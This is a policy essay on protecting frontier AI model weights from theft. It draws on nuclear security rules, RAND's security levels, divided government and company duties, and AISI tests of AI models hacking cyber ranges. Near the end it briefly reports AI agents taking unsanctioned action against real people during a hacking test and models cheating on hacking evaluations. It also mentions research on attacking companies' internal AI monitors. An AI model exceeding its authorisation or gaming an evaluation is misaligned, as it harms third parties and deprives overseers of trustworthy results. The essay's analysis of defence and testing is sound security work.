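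Security may burden a developer more by slowing its work than through direct spending. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks slower work is the main burden (Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). If fewer people can use the weights, fewer can contribute to a project, and if teams can't discuss their methods with each other, fewer people will notice a mistake. Brundage thinks a company couldn't accept its research slowing by half. He thinks few security measures come close to that alone, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

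The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data would force a company to move larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. The draft would also keep data from outside in isolation until software and human reviewers had checked it for hidden attacks.

Staff would face monitoring, and limits on where they could work after leaving. Under RAND's SL5, a company could use only hardware and software that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues want approved lists of manufacturers, but also several alternative suppliers where feasible. It would be hard to find even one chip supplier that could pass such checks, let alone several.

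Experts disagree about how much of this is necessary. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless developers drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that software that lets researchers use the weights but not copy them would ease much of the conflict. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought these limits very useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them useless and harmful to ordinary work.

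Experts disagreed even more about the benefits. Some believed that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If either group is right, paying for SL5 would be a waste, because SL3 would already be enough or SL5 would do little to hinder the most capable states. The case for SL5 therefore rests on the views in between, and a regulator would need to know which experts to believe before working out whether it was worth the cost.

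### Cost as a stated reason and cost in disguise

A regulator may reasonably decide that an attacker is real but too expensive to stop. That is different from deciding that the attacker is unlikely, but the two are easy to confuse. In 2003, for example, the nuclear regulator's staff gave both kinds of reason for reducing the size of the vehicle bomb.

An AI company could describe the same threat in two ways. It could say that it estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that a foreign service will recruit an engineer who can reach the weights, that preventing this would cost $400 million a year, and that it has decided to accept the risk. Or it could say only that such recruitment is unlikely.

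An outsider can argue with the first statement. Using the losses from the earlier example, 2 per cent of the company's own $5 billion loss is $100 million, so it makes sense for the company to accept the risk. But 2 per cent of the total $55 billion loss is $1.1 billion, so the public has good reason to object. An outsider can't do this calculation from the second statement, which also gives the government no reason to step in and the company no reason to reconsider if the defence becomes cheaper.

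If analysts lower their estimate of an attack's likelihood after learning the price of a defence, without any new intelligence, that is a sign that a decision about cost is being presented as a judgement about the threat. An outsider can detect this only by comparing the new estimate with an earlier written one, as GAO did using the NRC's January draft.

A company can call a defence impossible when it has decided not to pay for it. RAND's judgement that companies could not yet reach SL5 was about technology that didn't exist, which no company could have bought at any price in 2024. But when a measure takes four years to build, a company that declines to start can call it impossible for the next four years. Officials who hear that a defence is infeasible should ask when somebody could have started on it, and who decided not to.

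Banning officials from considering cost may make matters worse, because an official who can't openly reject a defence as too expensive has more reason to call the attack unlikely. The NRC is not allowed to consider cost when it sets the minimum level of protection, but critics suspected it of doing so anyway.

### The case for a weaker requirement

Strict rules would burden small companies most. A security measure that costs $1 billion a year would equal 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but twice the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Mitch and colleagues warn that such rules could keep new firms out of the market and leave it to a few rich ones. They recommend proportionality, which means matching requirements to a company's level of risk and capacity to comply.

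Risk and capacity can conflict. A small company with a dangerous model has little capacity to defend it, but the theft of its weights would harm the public as much as the theft of a large company's. If small firms were exempt, thieves would know to target them. Basing the requirement on what the model can do would be better, and would still spare most small firms because most don't build dangerous models. A small firm that did could rent space in a secure data centre and share the fixed costs with other tenants, although the shared site would be a more attractive target.

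The argument about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Security that slows American developers could help competitors in China, who may not face similar rules. The usual reply is that a lead is worthless if the rival can steal it. Whether that justifies the security depends on how much it slows research and how much it reduces the chance of theft. In a hypothetical case, a developer is six months ahead of its foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Strict security slows its research by 20 per cent, so it loses about 2.4 months of progress over a year. If only the lead matters, the security is worthwhile only if it cuts that year's chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. A cut of five points would justify a delay of about nine days.

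People who want strict security only to keep their country ahead therefore need to believe either that theft is very likely without it or that it hardly slows research. Both could be true, since the leading states are capable attackers and some measures cause little delay. But the trade-off between preventing theft and slowing research favours critics of strict security more than the usual reply to them suggests. The stronger argument for strict security is that it prevents harm to the public, because a terrorist group with a stolen model is dangerous whichever country is ahead.

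Critics also say that a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose most of their value. A rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Researchers also change jobs and take ideas with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who learns the latest techniques saves a lot of money. Protecting ideas against the strongest states would be even more disruptive than protecting weights. The measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for the top level include travel restrictions, a ban on working remotely with the protected ideas, and living quarters on site.

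A further argument is that the weights themselves may be losing importance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing used to train models and instead use a hundred times more to run them. A thief would then save only the training cost, which falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve, and would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model at scale. This could matter to a company that wants to sell a stolen model to millions of customers, but would matter less to a group that needs a few hundred answers about a pathogen, or to a state that already has the chips.

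The money might also do more good elsewhere. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked projects by cost-effectiveness, and the top six were all ways of sharing information, testing defences or planning for threats and incidents. Special hardware for protecting weights was not among those six, though it was on the experts' separate list of the most important projects.

### Are the weights still worth protecting?

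Brundage accepts much of this, and thinks it would cost too much to protect a large share of a company's ideas. But he argues that weights are easier to protect because they are so large. Writing down a trillion weights at one per second would take tens of thousands of years. Cables are much faster, but engineers can limit what goes through them. He also says that almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, including most of the developer's own researchers. A company could therefore guard the weights closely while letting questions and answers pass through a narrow, well-watched channel.

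He proposes sharing the cost of developing the technology and using it only for the few models that justify it. He compares weights to the private keys that secure much of the internet. Specialised organisations manage to protect those keys even though billions of people depend on them.

The reply about leaked ideas is fairly convincing. A rival who steals an idea must still find the chips, data and staff to train a model with it, which most criminal and terrorist groups cannot do. Stealing the weights lets an attacker skip that work. Protecting weights therefore remains useful against weaker attackers even if ideas leak constantly, but less useful against a state that could train a similar model within months.

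Brundage argues that people overstate what distillation can do. When he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 was still behind OpenAI's best models on various tests, even if distillation had helped to build it. That evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, and distillation may well have improved. A better reason to think distillation is limited is that someone using it to copy a model sees only the answers the developer allows through. If the developer's filters block questions about making a virus, the copier will learn much less about viruses than a thief who has the weights and can remove the safeguards. Distillation therefore weakens the commercial case for guarding weights more than the safety case.

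His reply is weaker on how protection would affect research. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights. These tasks are central to a frontier developer's work, and interpretability is part of making models safe. The comparison with private keys also has limits, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one small device, whereas a company has to load its weights onto thousands of chips to serve its customers.

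Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. That is very hard to achieve against a state that could train its own model. If a model would cost $5 billion to recreate, a state that stole it for $1 billion would still save $4 billion, and $1 billion is the most that RAND's strongest class of attacker can spend. Meeting Brundage's goal could then require more than SL5. A criminal gang with $1 million could not afford to recreate the model, so the defence only needs to make theft cost more than the gang has, and such a defence is far cheaper to build.

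## Which attackers should be the government's job?

A company may be able to make theft too expensive for a criminal gang, but it is much less likely to stop a foreign state. American nuclear law has handled a similar problem since 1967 by leaving some attackers to the government. Under the "enemy of the United States" rule, a power plant need not protect itself against an attack by a foreign government or another enemy of the country. The same rule for AI would excuse developers from defending against some of the most likely and most capable thieves of model weights.

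### The 1967 rule and the fear of Cuba

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), he wanted the Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, to consider the danger over the plant's expected life, from 1970 to 2011, and not just the state of the world in 1967.

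The hearing board asked the commission whether enemy attacks were relevant. Six days later the commission told the board not to consider them, and enclosed a proposed rule that put the commission's existing practice in writing. The commission adopted the rule that September.

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts licence applicants from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

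The commission gave three reasons. First, a civilian company could not accurately predict how an enemy would attack, or design a plant to withstand every modern weapon. Second, the country had always relied on its military to defend against enemy attacks, so all citizens shared the burden. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and the commission did not want to discuss the rest at public hearings. It added that a reactor's massive containment might still help in an attack.

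Siegel lost. The judges accepted the commission's view that making every applicant prove its plant safe from foreign enemies would stifle civilian nuclear power. They wrote that Congress expected an applicant to show that its plant was safe from the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not from whatever a foreign enemy might use against it in the future.

The NRC repeated the exemption for newer types of licence in *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007). The version in the NRC's newest licensing rules, as of May 2026, covers existing licensees as well as applicants.

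### From the attacker to the weapon

The rule depends on who the attacker is. It clearly covers Cuban bombers, but its phrase "other person" could also cover terrorists. Read that way after September 2001, it might have excused plants from defending against al Qaeda, the group that had prompted the NRC to revise its design basis threat. GAO found that the NRC did not use the rule this way. In 2003, the industry and one commissioner instead applied it to weapons, arguing that some weapons were signs that an attacker was an enemy of the United States.

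A weapon is good evidence that the attacker is a foreign military if hardly anyone else can get it, as with a bomber, but poor evidence if terrorists have used it for decades. The argument also has the odd result that a plant would have to defend against a terrorist group with rifles but not against the same group with something heavier, even though the government would have no more soldiers at the gate in the second case.

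The NRC also relied on a second test, whether a private security force could reasonably defend against the attack. This test depends on the defender, so the NRC can use it to excuse a plant from stopping terrorists as well as armies. Using it is more candid than calling a terrorist's weapon a sign of an enemy state, because the NRC admits that the attack could happen and that the guards might lose. But "reasonably" could refer to limits set by the weapons guards may legally carry, the land around a plant or the owner's money.

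GAO objected that the commissioners had no written criteria for either test. The commissioners had not settled whether to consider cost, or whether a plant could rely on what local, state and federal agencies were doing about a threat. GAO thought general definitions would be especially useful because the details of the decisions were secret, so the public had little else to judge the decisions by.

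If a nuclear plant may ignore an attacker because the government will deal with it, somebody should check that the government can. The Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security outside the plants' fences in 2005. By that December it had completed 14 reviews, and the country had 65 sites. The NRC's mock attacks tested the plants' own guards but did not directly test how outside agencies would respond.

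### What the same rule would do for AI

If a law on model weights copied the 1967 wording, developers would not have to defend against foreign intelligence services. That would exclude most attackers in RAND's two strongest classes, OC4 and OC5, even though the leading states routinely carry out OC4 operations.

The commission's strongest reason in 1967 was that the military would deal with the enemy, but that reason applies poorly to AI. A Cuban air raid on Florida would have been an act of war, which American forces could try to deter or repel. Stealing model weights is espionage, which states carry out in peacetime and try to hide. The military does not guard companies' servers against foreign hackers. The FBI does pursue spies, but Arnold (2025) complains in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that it tends to catch them after they have got in.

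The commission's point about practicality applies better to model weights, since nobody can yet build defences that meet SL5, RAND's top level. But many defences against lesser state operations also stop criminals, and a company often can't tell which it is facing. Both can use a stolen password, and states can hire criminals. If the law excused companies for thefts by foreign governments, a company that had lost its weights would have a strong reason to blame one.

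"Enemy" is also the wrong word for countries that spy, since friendly countries do it too. Read literally, the 1967 wording would require a developer to defend against an allied intelligence service but not a hostile one.

A better line would depend on what the attacker can do. For example, a law could require developers to stop any operation up to OC4, whoever is behind it, and make the government primarily responsible for the few that are stronger. Developers would still face a demanding requirement, and a company that lost its weights to routine state hacking would not be excused.

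### A state recruits an engineer

Suppose a foreign intelligence service learns that an engineer at a frontier developer has large debts and a brother living in its country. An officer posing as an investor befriends her at a conference. Months later he offers to pay her debts, mentions her brother, and asks for the weights, which she is allowed to work with.

| Stage | What the company can do | What the government can do |
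|---|---|---|
| The service picks her | Keep the number of people with access small | Learn of the service's interest and warn the company |
| The officer approaches her | Ask staff to report unusual contacts | Recognise the officer, and arrest or expel him |
| Somebody checks her background | Call referees and search the records open to employers | Search intelligence and police records too |
| She tries to copy the weights | Require a second person's approval, limit outgoing data, raise an alarm | Very little, unless the company calls |
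| The theft comes to light | Dismiss her and sue | Prosecute her and retaliate against the state |

One argument for making the company responsible is that it decides who can reach the weights and profits from them. Mitch and colleagues add that many frontier developers have the money and technical skill to protect themselves. The company's controls also work when it doesn't know that a foreign service is involved. But early on, it sees only an employee with a new friend. It cannot identify the officer or protect the brother, and a rule requiring two people fails if the service recruits both.

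Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state. He wants the government to security-clear the staff who work on the most dangerous models, audit the data centres and treat the models as state secrets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise calls the security of these companies a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

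In the example, the government might recognise the officer or refuse the engineer a clearance. But clearances do not stop every insider. Edward Snowden had one when he leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency (NSA). AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the NSA afterwards required two authorised people to approve sensitive actions and monitored its staff for unusual behaviour. A private developer would have to run controls like these itself day to day, and it would have less reason to pay for them if the whole duty belonged to the government.

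**Shared duty.** CSET favours building on what companies already do, with the government adding the intelligence and security expertise they lack. This gives the best chance of stopping the engineer, because each side can see things the other can't. But each may leave the work to the other. An agency might know about the officer but have nobody at the company with the clearance to receive a secret warning. The company might notice the engineer's odd requests for access and keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

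Sharing the duty therefore works only if somebody writes down who does what. The company could be responsible for making sure that no single employee can take the weights, whoever recruited that employee. The government could be responsible for warning the company, checking staff in the most sensitive jobs and pursuing the foreign intelligence service. An auditor could then test the company's part without secret intelligence, by checking whether one employee acting alone could get the weights out.

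### What help could the government give?

Mitch and colleagues interviewed a small sample of 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025. They asked which defences companies found hardest to put in place and where government help would be most useful, and heard specific complaints.

Some interviewees said that the government's information about threats was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that dealing with so many agencies was confusing. An industry expert said that officials shared too much technical data that companies could get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. For example, a warning that a particular state has made stealing weights a priority could justify years of spending, while a list of suspicious internet addresses helps a security team with its immediate work.

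Mitch and colleagues recommend that a single agency take the lead in working with AI companies. The agency could give some employees security clearances, or send declassified summaries that hide the source. The companies would search their systems for signs of the attack and report back even if they found nothing. Clearances allow more open discussion, but an employee who hears a secret often can't repeat it to the colleagues who need to act on it. Sending too many warnings can also cause a company to miss the one that matters.

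The researchers describe several ways for the government to vet staff:

- It could give them **full security clearances**, with continuing checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records. Only American citizens would be eligible, and the agency that does this work already had a large backlog.
- It could make **a more limited check**, for example for links to foreign intelligence services, and leave the decision about the job to the company. This could cover foreign citizens but would need new legal powers.
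- It could compare names with its databases and return only **a pass or a fail**. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

None of these would reliably catch the engineer in the example. She may have had no debts when she was hired, and a database of known spies will not include someone a spy has not yet met. Ongoing financial checks would have the best chance of catching her.

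Government attack teams could test whether the company's defences work against a state. They can use classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate, and they can run longer tests than commercial teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, spent eight months assessing one federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. But government teams are short of staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025. Companies may also worry about exposing their secrets or attracting regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders can watch the attackers work.

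### Who should pay?

The 1967 argument that all citizens share the burden of defence against an enemy implies that taxpayers should bear some of the cost. Arnold wants the government to invest in security alongside the companies. CSET suggests that DARPA and IARPA, which fund military and intelligence research, should pay for work on making frontier models easier to secure. Mitch and colleagues would use public money to test chips that isolate the weights while a model runs because, when they wrote, nobody had done this at the scale of the largest data centres.

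Research is the easiest of these to justify, since every developer can use the results. Paying for a company's own guards and buildings is harder to justify, because it may subsidise protection the company would have bought anyway. The government could limit this by paying only for defences beyond what the law requires.

The US government has already put money into partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories, which are best known for their work on nuclear weapons. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. This money is mainly for science, and it is a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo proposed for SL5 data centres.

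Model weights could be kept at a government site, but CSIS warns that sharing sites and data gives attackers more ways in. If a foreign intelligence service broke into a government laboratory's network to steal a commercial model, American officials might also think it was after nuclear secrets and respond much more forcefully. Fear of that response might deter some thieves, but a misunderstanding could be dangerous.

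### What was in place by late 2026

The government already offered some help when Mitch and colleagues wrote. The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, published advice and offered defence contractors threat intelligence and security testing. CISA had run exercises with AI companies and written a guide to sharing information about attacks. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed a dedicated centre for sharing threats to AI. In September 2026, American agencies publicly accused Chinese firms of distillation, which was the sort of high-level warning the industry expert had wanted.

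The government has also become more involved with the models themselves. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The same month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret work on safety measures and reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

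In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it, but the companies were still responsible for guarding it. VandeHei noted that they still "secure and police themselves".

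### Control, secrecy and foreign staff

VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. On the forum LessWrong, interstice (2026) shared the article and was most struck that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government might require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and require that it see the findings first.

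There may be good reasons for all this, since a broken code could expose banks and hospitals as well as armies. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it has its own reasons to want the findings first. A company that depends on the agency for warnings and vetting may find it hard to refuse other requests. That pressure would be lower if security help came from an office with no say over which models a company may release, though a company might still doubt how separate that office was from the one that decides on releases.

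Secrecy makes such arrangements hard to check. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share, but warns that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. Even Arnold, who has written books about excessive secrecy, would classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them. The government could keep the details of likely attacks secret and still publish which attackers it has taken responsibility for. If it doesn't publish this, the public can't tell whether anyone is defending against the attackers that companies may ignore.

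Clearances would also shut out many of the people who build these models. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and notes that a standard government background check can take months or years. Nevo and Brundage both answer that few staff need direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules need to cover only small groups. That answer works well if the aim is to protect only the weights, but less well for Arnold's proposal, because far more researchers need to know the methods.

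If Washington classified a model, allied countries would have a further problem, because the developer might be unable to run it in a European data centre or let European colleagues work on it. If the developer did keep a copy in Europe, American agencies could not vet the local technicians or arrest a spy on their own authority. Before the weights arrived, the two governments would have to agree on who would do the vetting and make arrests.

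## How is the requirement tested, and how quickly must it change?

Once a government and a company have settled which attackers the company must stop, someone has to test whether it can. The nuclear regulator tests plants with mock attacks, which have exposed weaknesses in their security, though the tests have also been flawed. AI developers have published very little about comparable tests. The attackers these developers face are also changing much faster than the nuclear regulator revised its requirement after September 2001.

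### How a mock attack works

In a force-on-force exercise, a team of mock attackers tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment that saboteurs would have to destroy to release radiation. As GAO explains, the team may use only the number of people, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection typically includes three attacks over three days.

Holt and Andrews write that both sides carry weapons modified to fire blanks and laser bursts, and that sensors on their clothing record the hits. A separate squad of guards protects the plant during the exercise. The defenders know an attack will come within a period of several hours, but not what form it will take.

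In November 2004 the NRC began a new programme that would test each site every three years instead of every eight. By 1 November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites. It had also approved an optional extra test, in which plants that clearly won the first two attacks could face an attacker stronger than the DBT. This is useful because passing the ordinary test shows that a plant can stop the attacker in the rule, but not by what margin.

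The NRC told GAO that sites had generally performed well. But at one site GAO watched, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in each of three attacks. In two of them, attackers reached their targets, though it was unclear whether the guards had already shot them. In those two attacks, guards left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the DBT specified, which left a breach in the perimeter uncovered that another attacker could have used.

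The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, about twice what the average site had spent on security between September 2001 and June 2004. It raised the guards' shelters to give them a better view, demolished buildings that attackers could hide behind, and put more guards near the vital equipment. The site then passed a second inspection.

### How a weak test lowers the requirement

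An owner who wants to pass will pay for the defences needed to stop the mock attack. If the mock attackers are weaker than those described in the rule, the plant can pass without meeting the rule, so the standard can drop in practice without anyone amending the rule.

GAO saw several ways in which this could happen:

- During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening.
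- At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position.
- The attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began, and the NRC followed the same timetable of day and night attacks each time.
- One site used volunteers with no security background as controllers, the people who observe each participant. The NRC concluded that their lack of training was one reason an exercise had no clear result.
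- An exercise ended when the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have to show that its inner ones worked.

Plants are supposed to assume that they may get no specific warning of a real attack, but the NRC gave them 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection. Some notice is unavoidable, because armed guards need to know that the attack is a test. But Danielle Brian of POGO thought two weeks was enough. In *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian* (2004), she also asked the NRC to hold most tests after dark and make the time of the attack harder to guess.

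The insider may be the most important example. The DBT included an active insider, but the exercises GAO watched used only a passive one, so a plant could apparently pass without showing that it could stop a violent employee.

Earlier tests were worse. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, GAO's 2003 report, examined exercises from 1991 to 2001. According to a summary in EHS Today, plants used more guards than on a normal day, and the mock attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics.

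### Who plays the attacker?

The NRC told the industry to assemble a properly trained attack force from security officers at many plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut, a security contractor, to supply and manage it. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards.

POGO complained to the NRC's chairman that it had expected the commission to develop its own teams. In September 2004, GAO also questioned the force's independence. According to Holt and Andrews, GAO noted an accusation that Wackenhut had cheated in earlier exercises involving the Department of Energy.

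The arrangement had some merit, because experienced guards know where a plant is weak and a trained team was a clear improvement on the earlier attackers. But Wackenhut could lose a contract if its guards did badly, and its attackers could help those guards in ways that an inspector would struggle to prove, such as choosing a slightly worse route. In the 2005 Energy Policy Act, Congress made the three-yearly exercises a legal requirement and told the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results, but let the NRC decide what was necessary.

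### How do AI companies test their security?

An AI developer can hire a red team to try to break in, pay auditors to check its systems and records, or let a government team do either. *AI Security Priorities* warns that regulators and organisations still lack practical ways to verify that a company meets security standards, including RAND's levels. Reliable testing tools do not yet exist for some attacks specific to AI. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teams, matched to particular adversaries, second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness.

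When a developer chooses and pays its own tester, such as Irregular, some of the same conflict of interest exists, because the developer can take its business elsewhere after a harsh report. The conflict is milder than Wackenhut's because a testing firm need not run the defences it tests, and finding problems can bring it more work. The firm's position is closer to a financial auditor's. After audits failed to expose the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors.

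Little about the results is public. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it had expanded testing of its security controls because it could not rule out that an upcoming model had critical hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, according to its list of work. But no frontier developer appears to have published a test in which a team imitated a stated class of attacker, such as RAND's OC3, and tried to steal the developer's weights. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a company's own claim that it has reached a given security level.

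An AI developer could publish more than this without helping thieves much. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on two American government tests. The attack teams gained control of the whole Windows domain in both organisations, and only one had security staff who detected and contained the initial intrusion. A similar account from an AI developer would show whether anyone noticed the attackers and how far they got.

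Stronger attackers are harder to imitate. Commercial tests usually last two or three months, which is long enough for a small team to imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but nobody is likely to employ 100 people for a year to imitate a routine state operation. Testers can save time by starting partway through the attack. A developer could give them an engineer's password and a map of the network, as if a spy had already obtained both, and see whether they could get a dummy file the size of the weights out of the building. The result would mean little unless the developer also disclosed what it had given the testers and whether its security staff were expecting the test.

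### From the attacks of 2001 to a finished defence

The NRC issued emergency orders five months after the September 2001 attacks. It adopted the new DBT in April 2003, 19 months after the attacks, and the deadline for putting the new defences in place was 29 October 2004, 37 months after them. The Department of Energy was about as slow to replace its own requirement. The NRC then expected to need until 2007 to test every site once, so some plants might not be tested against the new attacker until about six years after the attacks.

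The commissioners expected "regulatory stability" after 2003, meaning that a plant that had just ordered concrete barriers and hired guards to defend against one kind of attacker would not have to start again for another a year later. They still wanted their staff to look for new threats and recommend changes to the rules, but the expectation of stability presumably made them less willing to act on what the staff found.

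That was a reasonable trade-off for reactors, because rifles and truck bombs changed little between 2001 and 2004. It would be a poor one for computer attacks, which change faster.

### What changed between April and December 2026

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack soon afterwards. On 1 December, AISI reported that two later OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

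| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended, with a route for the attacker built in | Hardened, with no route built in on purpose |
| Successful attempts | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished |
| Active defenders | None | Automated protection on the machines, but no person or AI responding |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI had spent five months building. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." These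 results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and news coverage of the December test.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models also had a narrow goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

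The lack of active defenders matters most for model weights. A developer that limits outgoing data is relying on its staff to notice a thief during the days or weeks that the copying takes. Zero Energy had no security staff, and the attacking models did not have to copy a terabyte of data out. The test therefore shows that AI can cheaply take over a well-built network that nobody is watching, which is an important part of stealing weights but not all of it.

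Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits when the model had to attack real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. However, AISI thought that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve on the results of its own tests.

### Why a small budget no longer means a weak attacker

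RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, is one person with several days and $1,000. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run is well within all three limits. RAND's experts assumed that such a person would have little skill, and gave them at most a 20 per cent chance of finding a previously unknown software flaw. Someone who can rent the skill for $168 no longer fits that assumption, even though they are still one person with the same budget.

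The attacker still needs a capable model that will not refuse to help. They could bypass a model's safeguards, steal a model, or wait for one that anyone can download. AISI found in 2026 that leading downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra could appear between March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

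Cheap AI helps much less with the rest of a spy's work. It won't get an agent through an in-person job interview, and bribery still takes money. The same attacker could therefore be as good as a crime syndicate at hacking and no better than an amateur at everything else, which RAND's single ranking cannot represent.

A regulator could deal with this by making AI help a separate adversary characteristic. For instance, the rule might specify attackers who have the best downloadable model, with its safeguards removed, and $10,000 of computing. The required adversary would then get stronger whenever a better model came out, without anyone rewriting the rule, and testers would know which model to use. But another company's release could put a developer in breach overnight. Giving developers three months to adjust would be fairer, but would leave the weights exposed for up to that long.

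### What AI does for the defenders

Frontier developers have their strongest models before anyone else does, so they can use them to look for their own weaknesses first. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for settings that would let an attacker in.

Zero Energy shows why this could help. AISI built the network with a specialist security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, but the router mistake remained until the models exploited it. A company that ran such a model against its own network could find a mistake like this before a thief did. At $168 a run, weekly tests would cost less than $9,000 a year. A real developer's network is much larger and would cost more to test, but testing it every week instead of every three years may well be affordable.

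The defenders still have to fix what they find, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. The tests also need close supervision. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has also found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so somebody has to check how a model got in before counting the attempt as a success.

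### Review dates, triggers and long-term plans

AISI measures a model's hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become between revisions of a security rule if either rate continued.

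| Time between revisions | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months, the shortest interval the IAEA suggests | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 19 months, as for the 2003 DBT | 5.2 times | 16 times |
| 37 months, as for the defences against it | 25 times | 230 times |

A model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as dangerous, and either trend might not continue. But even at the slower rate, a developer that took 37 months to respond would be preparing for an attacker that others had surpassed long before.

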